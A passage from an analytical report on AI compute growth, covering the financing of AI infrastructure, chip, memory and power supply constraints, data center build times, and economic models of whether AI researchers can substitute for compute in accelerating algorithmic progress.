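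Lenders are still willing to lend but want higher returns, especially from weaker borrowers. Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds around the end of October and received orders for as much as $115 billion. Interest rates ranged from 4.85% on two-year bonds to 6.35% on 40-year ones, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Unveils $25 Billion Debt Spree To Fuel AI Dominance* (2026). In November, Meta paid 2.2 percentage points more than the US government on bonds maturing in 2056, about 0.9 points more than on a comparable bond in April.

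CoreWeave has had a much harder time. *KI-Anleihen* reports that its 9.625% bonds due in 2032 fell to about 75% of their face value. A buyer at that price would earn nearly 13% a year from interest alone. In March, CoreWeave had borrowed at about 5.9% with debt secured by its chips and customer contracts, so lenders distinguish between the company's own credit and that of its best customers.

Companies can also sell shares to raise money that they do not have to repay, though this dilutes existing owners. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities. Meta announced an offering of roughly $95 billion with support from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom. As with Anthropic's TPUs, suppliers are helping to fund a customer's purchases.

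A fall in share prices makes this financing more expensive, because a company has to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum. Meta's shares fell 7% on October 22 after it reported its results, though it still held more than $82 billion in cash and securities. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, described the AI boom as dependent on the "continued kindness of capital markets". Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% on October 29, their largest one-day fall since it went public. *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) reports that Amazon's shares fell by as much as 7% in after-hours trading that day. The Financial Times calculated that the four largest hyperscalers lost almost $900 billion of market value after their reports.

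Capex was only one cause of the share price falls. Alphabet's advertising revenue was $1.4 billion below expectations, according to Mint's *Alphabet shares drop 13.5%, set for biggest 1-day drop* (2026), and Intel issued a sales warning on the day of Amazon's report. Investors reacted well to Microsoft's results, which showed high spending but also positive cash flow and 48% growth in its cloud service, Azure. Investors seem to be judging whether each company can turn its spending into revenue. None of the four has responded to the falls by announcing lower spending for 2027.

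### How long spending could keep doubling

In May 2026, Epoch AI argued that compute growth of 4× a year would soon require capex to more than double annually, which would be feasible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. In August, it argued from Anthropic's case that money is unlikely to be the near-term limit. The two views are compatible because they concern different years. Investors who manage trillions can lend $50 billion to a company with fast-growing sales, but as a group they cannot lend several times more every year.

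The five hyperscalers' operating cash flow was running at about $720 billion a year in 2026. By a rough calculation, it would cover most of the $1 trillion required in 2027 if it kept growing by 29% a year and all of it went into capex. In 2028 it would reach $1.2 trillion, leaving about $1 trillion of the required $2.2 trillion for outside investors. The gap would grow to about $3.5 trillion in 2029 and $9 trillion in 2030. By comparison, US companies of all kinds had sold a record $1.88 trillion of investment-grade bonds in 2026 by early November. Other buyers of computing hardware, such as SpaceX and the Chinese hyperscalers, would bring their own cash, but not nearly enough to fill such a large gap.

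Lenders will provide such sums only if they expect AI to earn enough to repay them. On the required path, companies would buy about $19 trillion of hardware and buildings between 2027 and 2030. In Epoch's data center model, each dollar of servers costs 24 cents a year and each dollar of buildings costs 13 cents. At those rates, if servers make up 70% of the total, the yearly cost would be about $4 trillion, excluding power and staff. Anthropic's annualized revenue in May 2026 and OpenAI's in February add up to about $72 billion.

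Revenue would therefore have to grow more than fiftyfold, or about 2.4× a year until the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue has been growing much faster, rising tenfold in 2025 and roughly fivefold in the first five months of 2026. Advertising and other cloud services can also pay for some of the hardware. It is less clear whether customers would spend $4 trillion a year on AI, which is about 6% of the world's wages if workers everywhere receive 60% of output, as they do in the United States.

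Epoch AI argued in early 2025 that companies might spend far more. If AI could do any job, a business would be willing to pay roughly as much for compute as it now pays its employees. Spending on all computing hardware was then about 0.6% of US output, so matching the 60% that goes to labor would mean a hundredfold increase. Better algorithms would speed this up by making AI a cheaper replacement for human work, so they would give companies a reason to spend more even as they reduced the spending that tenfold growth requires.

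The same article describes a less encouraging precedent. US spending on computing infrastructure rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of output in 2000, then fell after the dot-com crash and has never regained that share. Computers kept getting cheaper, but once most people had one, lower prices did not raise total spending. Spending on AI could follow the same course if AI remains a tool that assists workers without replacing many of them.

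Credit analysts expect spending to fall far short of the required path. S&P expects the six companies it covers to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027 and to recover only by 2029, according to 王. A recovery by then would be very unlikely if capex were still more than doubling each year. JPMorgan expects AI capex to level off in 2028, after reaching $1.4 trillion. It has also forecast $5.5 trillion of AI infrastructure spending "by 2030", but this is probably a running total, since spending that much in a single year would contradict the plateau.

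If spending leveled off at $1.4 trillion, annual growth in effective compute for a developer with a constant share of that spending would gradually slow to about 4.5×, unless algorithms improved faster than 3× a year.

The required spending reaches 2% of world output in 2028, about 5% in 2029 and 10% in 2030. Because it grows 2.2× a year, doubling the share of output that the world is willing to invest delays the point at which spending reaches the limit by only about ten months. Spending $2.2 trillion in 2028 looks possible if AI revenue keeps growing quickly and lenders stay confident. The $5 trillion required in 2029 would probably need AI to be replacing paid work on a large scale by then.

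In *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, the optimal world investment under standard assumptions is about $25 trillion. This is more than a fifth of a year's world output and about 25 times the $1 trillion that Epoch suggested for 2027. In the model, more effective compute allows AI to perform a larger share of the economy's tasks. Output can then grow far beyond what human workers could produce, and the gains are large enough to justify giving up a great deal of consumption now to reach them sooner.

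The $25 trillion figure is a poor forecast of what companies will spend. The model's planner knows in advance how much compute automation requires, whereas real lenders must allow that another trillion dollars may not be enough. The planner also counts benefits to all of society, but a company can repay its debts only from what its customers pay. And the optimal investment is lower if the value of extra compute depends on things that money cannot quickly buy, such as better data or new ways of organizing work.

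The result is more useful as an argument that today's spending is not obviously excessive. If full automation is worth many times the world's current output, even a modest chance of reaching it could justify investing more than $1 trillion a year. The result does not show that $25 trillion could be spent well in a single year, because chip factories and power companies could fill only a small part of the orders.

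## Chips, data centers and the time needed to build them

Companies can add compute only as fast as manufacturers make chips and builders complete data centers and supply them with power. Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year. If a developer's share of those chips stays constant, its effective compute grows tenfold a year only if algorithms improve 4× a year. The leading developers have increased their compute faster than world supply has grown by taking a larger share of it, but they can do that for only a few more years.

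### World supply of AI chips

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power added each quarter grew roughly 6× in 2023, when Nvidia began selling H100s in large numbers, and about 2.5× a year from 2024. In Epoch's data, Nvidia and Google sold about 117,000 H100-equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 and 693,000 a year later, a 5.9-fold increase. Epoch had earlier estimated growth of 3.3× a year, with an interval of 2.7× to 4.1×. That estimate is higher than 2.5× mainly because Epoch fitted one line to all sales since the start of 2022, which averages the 2023 surge with the slower growth that followed.

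A change in coverage may also have raised the earlier estimate. Epoch's figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin only in 2024, although these companies were already selling chips before then. They supplied about a quarter of the computing power sold in the first three months of 2024, so adding them to the data would appear as growth. Epoch thought the effect was probably minimal.

An older Epoch AI series covering only Nvidia chips shows total computing power growing 2.3× a year since 2019, so the current 2.5× looks like a return to the usual pace after one exceptional year. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips, which had no recorded sales by July 2026 but have since begun selling. Epoch AI also reports that shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

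The 2.5× rate also fits company spending. Hyperscalers' capex grows 1.7× a year and price-performance improves 1.49× a year, which multiply to about 2.5×. With algorithms improving 3× a year, effective compute would grow 7.5× a year, or about 420-fold over three years, compared with 1,000-fold at tenfold annual growth.

The world's stock of chips is still growing slightly faster than sales. Companies had sold 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about 13 million of them in that year. If sales grow 2.5× in 2026, they will reach 33 million and bring the total to about 53 million, 2.7 times the 2025 total. If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, growth in the stock will settle at the same rate as earlier sales become a smaller share of the total.

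### How leading developers outgrow the world

OpenAI says the data centers it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Capacity therefore grew about 3× a year. Computing power grew faster, at about 4× a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. This growth raised OpenAI's share of the world's compute.

The table uses Epoch AI's September 2026 estimates of the compute that five developers used at the end of 2025. The last column assumes that 16 million H100-equivalents were running worldwide.

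| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6.13 million | – | 38% |

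Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had 20–30% of the world's compute. The upper end is based on chips taking two quarters to install instead of one, which would mean that only 12 million were running. The rest of the world's compute went to uses such as choosing advertisements, serving cloud customers and running smaller developers' models.

If a developer's compute grows by a factor of g each year and the world's grows by w, its share grows by g ÷ w. The time it takes to go from a share s to a larger share S is

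**years = log(S ÷ s) ÷ log(g ÷ w)**

In Epoch's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% share that grows by a third each year, and the formula gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years.

If algorithms contribute 3× a year, tenfold growth in effective compute requires 3.3× growth in physical compute. That is a third more than the 2.5× growth in world supply, the same ratio as above. Starting with a combined 20% of world supply, OpenAI and Anthropic could keep this up for 5.6 years before they needed every AI chip in the world. If all five developers in the table tried it, they would reach that point in 3.3 years, around the spring of 2029. If the five quadrupled their compute every year, they would reach it in two years. These times are upper limits, since other users will not give up all their chips.

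Both companies are still expanding quickly. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will have grown 2.5× a year since 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about triple the 2025 figure. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more compute but did not add to the world's supply of chips.

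H100 rental prices rose 35% during 2026, probably because of competition for existing chips. Higher prices price out users with less money, such as university researchers, which helps concentrate compute in the companies whose revenue is growing fastest.

Once a developer's share of world compute stops rising, growth in its effective compute slows to the 7.5× a year that world supply allows. To keep physical compute growing 4× a year, the whole industry would have to increase its chip spending 2.7× a year. Epoch does not expect progress to stop at that point, because even if budgets stayed flat, the stock of chips would keep growing for years and developers could still train new models with the compute they had.

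### Chip fabrication, packaging and memory

An AI chip combines logic dies, which perform the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the dies with data. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes the logic dies for nearly all leading AI chips and then joins them to the memory in a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of any one component limits the number of finished chips, and the scarcest component has changed several times.

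Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and by late 2025 memory had become perhaps the tightest constraint, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). In May 2026, the Washington think tank CNAS said that logic wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into dies, were one of the tightest constraints and that memory was also very short. In *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), CNAS expected shortages to last at least until the end of the year.

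Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. In principle, buyers of AI chips could therefore obtain about eight times as much logic production by outbidding the makers of phones and other electronics.

AI chip designers cannot quickly get more manufacturing capacity. TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, which make the newest AI chips, went from about 70% utilization in early 2025 to around 100% by the end of that year, partly because TSMC delayed maintenance. Long-term contracts cover much of the capacity, and TSMC reserves some for customers with steady demand, such as Apple, even at lower prices. It reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity.

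The shortage arose because TSMC and the large memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though demand for AI chips was already growing rapidly. After the pandemic, they had expanded to meet orders that turned out to be inflated, because customers had ordered the same chips twice to make sure they got them. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that building too much for AI would be a "big disaster" for the company.

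A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to four years to build and sometimes longer. Customers have already booked TSMC's 2-nanometer capacity through 2028, as well as all the capacity of its planned fourth fab in Arizona, where construction had not begun by May. In April 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, expected supply to catch up with demand only in 2027.

The memory shortage may last longer. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM. Each gigabyte of HBM takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so making more HBM leaves fewer wafers for the memory in phones and computers. Prices of some ordinary memory chips rose more than 600% in 2025. The chief executive of SK Hynix has said the shortage could continue until 2030.

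Higher memory prices also threaten the improvement in price-performance that tenfold growth relies on. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip component costs rose from 52% to 63% between early 2024 and late 2025. At that share, a doubling of HBM prices would raise total component costs by 63%, more than a year's improvement in computing power per dollar could offset.

### Electric power

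Before chips became the main constraint, companies most often lacked power for their data centers. Microsoft still described energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI's executives said in early 2026 that their limit had moved from power to chips. CNAS points out that the shortages are connected, because a company that expects to lack power orders fewer chips. Chipmakers then have less reason to expand, and chips are scarce when the power arrives.

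All the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw more than 10 gigawatts at full load, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Servers, networking and cooling roughly double that. The energy efficiency of leading chips improves by about 40% a year, so computing power that grows 2.5× a year needs about 1.8× as much electricity each year.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecasts that AI data centers in the United States will need 20 to 30 gigawatts of power by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but half in France and 90% in Britain. Large countries can therefore supply the current buildout, although a particular site may wait years for a grid connection.

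At 1.8× a year, however, electricity demand grows tenfold in about four years. American AI data centers that needed 30 gigawatts in late 2027 would need 300 by late 2031, or half of what the country now generates. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, with 3× coming from algorithms, demand would reach 300 gigawatts sooner, because physical compute would have to grow 3.3× a year and electricity 2.4×.

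### The largest data centers

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment in November 2026. Anthropic uses the site. Colossus 2 follows with 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's Abilene site in Texas has 824. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, because its chips do more work per watt, but it holds only about 3% of the world's AI compute.

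Epoch AI estimates that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year. That rate comes from only ten record-holding observations. When Epoch randomly varied its estimates of the sites' sizes and opening dates to reflect their uncertainty, most of the rates fell between 2.3× and 5.1×. The record for electrical power has doubled more slowly, about every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

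Growth in the size of the largest data center is about to pause. In June 2026, Epoch expected no data center to have much more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2027 and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million in January 2028. From Colossus 2's present size, that is growth of about 2.2× a year. Total supply can still grow during the pause because companies are building dozens of other large sites. The pause matters more for training runs that need all their chips in one place, though developers have begun to link separate campuses.

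Gigawatt data centers now take less time to build than many conventional power plants. Epoch AI (2025) found that construction can take two years or less. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a range from just over a year to about 3.6 years, based on Epoch's data. Quartz (2026) reports that the shortest projected time was 12 months, for Colossus 2.

These times start when land clearing or construction becomes visible in satellite images or permits, according to Epoch AI. The full wait is longer because a company must first find a site, arrange finance and negotiate for power. The times end when the first gigawatt is available, which may be well before the whole campus is complete.

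Quartz reported in 2026 that Epoch expected five gigawatt-scale data centers to open that year. By November, at least three had probably opened. Epoch normally estimates a site's total power, including cooling and other overheads, by multiplying the power of its computing equipment by about 1.2 for hyperscalers such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for other operators. This gives totals of about 1.2 gigawatts for New Carlisle, 1.3 for Colossus 2 and 1.2 for Abilene.

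Lordstown, Ohio, where OpenAI has a site, banned future data centers, and OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at its Abilene site, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*. Microsoft took over the Abilene expansion, so OpenAI's withdrawal affected who would use the compute more than how much there would be.

### The argument from lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a 2025 article for Epoch AI that compute growth would slow because larger projects have longer lead times, which they measure from planning a new model to deploying it. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days, but one that needs millions may have to wait for new power plants and fabs.

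| Main constraint | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | About 0 years |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 0.5 years |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Substantially upgrading a fab | $30 billion | 2 years |
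| Building a new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Investment grows 10,000-fold from the top of the table to the bottom, while lead time rises by four to five years, or roughly one year for every tenfold increase in investment. Edelman and Ho based the entries on past projects. For example, Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100 chips to a cluster, and equipment for upgrading a fab takes 12 to 18 months to arrive before installation can begin.

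A company could keep longer lead times from slowing growth by ordering everything it expects to need years in advance. But investors do not know whether a thousand times more compute would pay for itself, so Edelman and Ho expect them to invest in steps of about tenfold and check the returns from each before committing to the next. Longer lead times then slow growth by delaying the evidence investors need for each new step.

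OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 2.2× in the year to mid-2025, and at that rate a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. If longer lead times added a year to that, growth would slow to 1.8× a year, and if they added two years, it would slow to 1.6×. Edelman and Ho estimate that OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar stock of compute around 2030 on the existing trend, but only around 2035 with longer lead times.

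Several things could shorten the delays in scaling up compute. Investors might not have to wait for a finished product if benchmarks became better at predicting a model's economic value. Companies can also save time by applying for permits before they have secured funding, or by opening a large site one building at a time. xAI finished the first phase of Colossus 1 in 122 days, while such a project would normally take one to two years. Construction robots or a government program on the scale of the Manhattan Project could speed things up further.

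Edelman and Ho still expected a slowdown but were unsure of its size. Their main estimate was a year of extra lead time per tenfold increase, though they later treated eight months as the central figure and four as plausible. They expected training runs to slow later than total compute, because a developer could keep enlarging its runs for another year or two by giving them more of its chips.

So far, OpenAI's spending has sped up. The tripling that Brockman described for 2026 is well above the 2.2× the article used for its forecast. Companies have also committed money far ahead of the returns, including about $1 trillion of leases on data centers they have not yet begun to use. Some construction is also ahead of the article's schedule. Epoch now expects Meta to complete Hyperion in 2028, whereas the article estimated late 2029 or 2030.

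The argument has held up better for fabs. Chips are scarce in 2026 because manufacturers waited for proof of demand and then needed years to respond, the mechanism Edelman and Ho described. Edelman and Ho expected the caution to come from AI developers and their investors, but it came from the chipmakers. If developers keep spending on data centers without waiting for returns, longer lead times for fabs are more likely to slow growth than those for data centers.

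### Forecasts from 2025 and what companies built

Most 2025 forecasts of fast growth have turned out to be slightly too low. In the compute forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, the world's stock of compute grows from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.3× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the largest AI computing clusters had grown 2.5× a year, their power needs 2.0× and their hardware costs 1.9×.

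The table extends both sets of rates to late 2026. For the largest site, it starts from Colossus 1 in February 2025, with 200,000 chips and about 300 megawatts.

| Quantity | Basis of the forecast | Forecast for late 2026 | Estimate for late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI compute | *AI 2027* | 43 million H100-equivalents | About 53 million |
| Computing power of the largest site | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 0.95 million H100-equivalents | 1.5 million |
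| Power of the largest site, including cooling | *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | 1.0 gigawatts | 1.2–1.3 gigawatts |

The estimate for the world stock is provisional because it assumes that sales grew 2.5× in 2026. *AI 2027*'s path gives 19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, close to the 20 million that companies had sold by then. To reach 100 million by the end of 2027, companies would have to sell about 47 million that year, 1.4 times the 33 million estimated for 2026. The forecast could therefore come true even if growth in chip sales slowed sharply.

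*AI 2027* also projected that a leading company would use 15–20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025. If its share rose by a third each year, it would reach about 19% by the end of 2027.

A forecast for a single site was also close. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post on slowing compute growth, predicted that Abilene would have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, equivalent to 1.0 to 1.25 million H100s. In June, Epoch projected that the site would reach the equivalent of about 1.0 million H100s by the start of November.

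The largest site's lead over the forecast may be temporary. Growth of 2.5× a year from Colossus 1 would put the largest site at 2.1 million H100-equivalents by September 2027. If Colossus 2 were still the largest then, with 1.5 million, the largest site would be almost 30% below the trend until Cedar Rapids or Hyperion opened.

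## Whether compute and researchers are substitutes

If the supply of chips grows more slowly, algorithms have to improve faster to keep effective compute growing tenfold a year. Researchers improve algorithms by thinking of better methods and testing them on chips. If more research effort can make up for missing compute, algorithms could keep improving while hardware lags behind, particularly once AI systems do much of the research. But if every new idea needs a large experiment, a slowdown in hardware would slow algorithms too. Economists have begun to measure how far researchers and compute can replace each other, but their results depend on whether they measure compute by the number of operations or by the number of experiments it can run.

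### Replacing judgment and replacing staff

A lab with plenty of chips can test a hundred versions of a model and keep the best, while one with few chips needs a good researcher to guess which three to try. The first lab is using research compute (the compute used for experiments) in place of judgment. A lab can also replace human staff with inference compute (the compute that runs trained models) by running AI systems that write code, analyze results and plan the next test.

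AI workers could replace human researchers without replacing the chips needed for experiments. A company might run a million AI workers, each as good as a human researcher, and still have too few chips to test their ideas. This possibility is central to the debate about a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional hardware.

In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both optimists and skeptics distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. Two participants thought that AI systems could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Such systems would need more experiments, because they would have to test many ideas that an experienced researcher would reject.

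### Shulman's argument from chip research

Carl Shulman's case that AI workers could speed up research starts from a study usually cited as evidence of diminishing returns. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips at the usual pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the 2023 interview with Patel, Shulman compared that increase with the gain the researchers achieved in computing power per dollar, which was about a millionfold. A millionfold gain is about 20 doublings and an 18-fold increase is a little over four, so each doubling of research labor came with four to five doublings of computing power per dollar.

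Better chips would let a company run more AI researchers, whereas they did not create more human ones. If computing power doubles, the AI workforce doubles, while the next doubling requires only about 1.16 times as much research effort. If twice as many workers make progress twice as fast, each doubling takes about 58% as long as the one before. Shulman thought the same logic applied to software, where the number of researchers had been doubling every several years and algorithmic efficiency had been doubling in less than a year.

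The argument assumes that an AI worker can do everything a human researcher does and that twice as many workers get twice as much done. It also assumes that research can speed up without a proportional increase in anything else, though Shulman acknowledged that any other necessary input would eventually become a bottleneck. The history of the chip industry is no test of this last assumption, because investment grew along with the workforce.

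Shulman thought the process could start before AI matches humans in every respect. A company could use thousands of copies of a weaker system to do one person's work, for example by having them vote on an answer. He thought the point to watch for was when AI contributes about as much to research as the human staff do. An eight-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency might then fall to four months.

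### A production function for AI research

Economists describe the relationship between inputs and output with a production function. The one below comes from Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*:

**rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ**

A is the quality of algorithms, K is research compute, and L is research labor, whether human or AI. F combines K and L into a single measure of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work.

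For F, Whitfill and Wu use a formula with a constant elasticity of substitution:

**F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ**

The weight γ shows how much compute matters relative to labor. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is about the percentage by which a cost-minimizing company will increase its compute per researcher if compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor. The two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, K^γ × L^(1−γ).

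If compute and labor are complements, adding labor alone can raise research effort only up to a ceiling. If today's compute and labor both equal 1, and labor grows without limit while compute stays fixed, L^ρ shrinks toward zero because ρ is negative, and F approaches γ^(1/ρ). With equal weights and σ = 0.71, ρ is about −0.4 and the ceiling is about 0.5^(−2.5), so even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could raise research effort to only about 5.7 times today's level.

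The table applies the formula to several elasticities. The columns for 10, 100 and 1,000 times as much labor use a weight of one-half for compute.

| σ | ρ | 10× labor | 100× labor | 1,000× labor | Ceiling, compute weight ½ | Ceiling, compute weight ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2.0× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4× | 3.9× | 4.9× | 5.7× | 2.8× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8× | 6.0× | 10× | 32× | 7.6× |
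| 0.91 | −0.1 | 3.0× | 7.7× | 18× | 1,024× | 58× |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2× | 10× | 32× | None | None |

Small differences in σ have little effect when labor grows tenfold but a very large effect when it grows without limit. The ceiling also depends on the weight on compute. At σ = 0.83, raising that weight from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32× to less than 8×.

Whitfill and Wu derived when this model produces a software intelligence explosion, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that hardware stays fixed. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which some evidence suggests is possible. If σ is exactly 1, it requires φ + (1 − γ)λ to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed hardware caps research effort, so φ alone has to exceed 1. If φ did exceed 1, even a fixed human staff would eventually cause an explosion, which they consider implausible.

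### What four companies' choices suggest

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from what AI companies had bought. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 company-years. If companies minimize their costs, then

**ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)**

so σ is the slope of a line relating compute per employee to relative prices. They assumed that AI did none of the research labor before 2025, and allowed each company to have its own constant.

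The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58, which makes compute and labor strong substitutes. At that elasticity, if compute became ten times cheaper relative to wages, a company would use about 380 times as much compute per researcher, and its spending on compute would rise about 38-fold relative to salaries.

They then replaced research compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the size of its largest model. They calculated this number by dividing research compute by the compute used to train that model, then multiplying by a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

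The result reverses because the price of an operation fell while the price of a large experiment rose. Operations became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies shifted their spending toward compute, as one would expect if the two were substitutes. Large experiments became more expensive because training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell. With runs growing 5× a year and price-performance improving 1.49× a year, the cost of an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier size rises about 3.4× a year. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, as one would expect if researchers could not do without them.

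Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods.

| Version | σ, counting operations | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Local wages used to correct for possible bias | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

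They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the estimates that count operations are less consistent than that. The 0.89 in the last row would make compute and labor weak complements. The 1.49 for the years since 2020 has a standard error of more than 0.6, so it is also compatible with the two being complements.

The data on research compute are the weakest part of the study. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most companies and years, so they assumed that research compute was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, which would make the rest nine times as large as the final runs. The two sources probably define training differently. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor for every company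 and year, σ would not change, but if the true ratio rose or fell over time, both of the study's estimates of σ could be badly wrong.

The assumption that research compute is always one-third of training compute creates a further problem for the estimate based on frontier experiments. It implies that every company in the data can run the same number of frontier experiments every year. The regression then predicts compute per employee while controlling for training compute, although compute per employee is itself calculated from training compute. Much of the close fit is therefore automatic, and the estimate of σ depends only on how staff numbers moved with prices. It provides very little evidence about how companies traded researchers for experiments.

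The wage and staff figures are also rough. Financial statements gave average pay at DeepMind through 2023 and at OpenAI for 2016 to 2018, but most other wages came from job advertisements, salary websites and similar sources. The staff counts included people who did no research.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls these findings inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) also consider the evidence mixed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, they conclude that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they have to.

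The history of algorithms gives some reason to think large experiments matter. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, so a lab that tested both only on tiny models would have underestimated that advantage. But researchers can sometimes predict the results of large runs from small ones, and they may get better at it. If the smallest useful experiment shrinks from a hundredth of a frontier run to a thousandth, a lab can run ten times as many experiments with the same chips.

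### Davidson's case against a hard ceiling

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, argued that the compute bottleneck is probably weaker than economic data suggest. He was responding to Epoch AI, which had pointed to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7 between labor and capital in American manufacturing. If the same elasticity applied to AI research, with labor and compute weighted equally, progress could never become more than about six times as fast as today without more compute.

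Davidson thought a limit below tenfold was implausible because unlimited skilled labor could improve every part of the software, design better experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small tests. A washing machine factory has few similar ways to improve. This argument relies on Davidson's judgment and conversations with AI researchers, so someone who expects smaller gains from better planning can accept a limit below tenfold.

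Davidson also doubted that estimates from other industries could support such a long extrapolation. These estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital changes by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also tend to cover short periods. Over longer periods, companies find ways of working that suit their new mix of inputs, and estimated elasticities move closer to 1. A very capable AI workforce might reorganize its research in weeks, though it would still need some experiments to learn which methods work.

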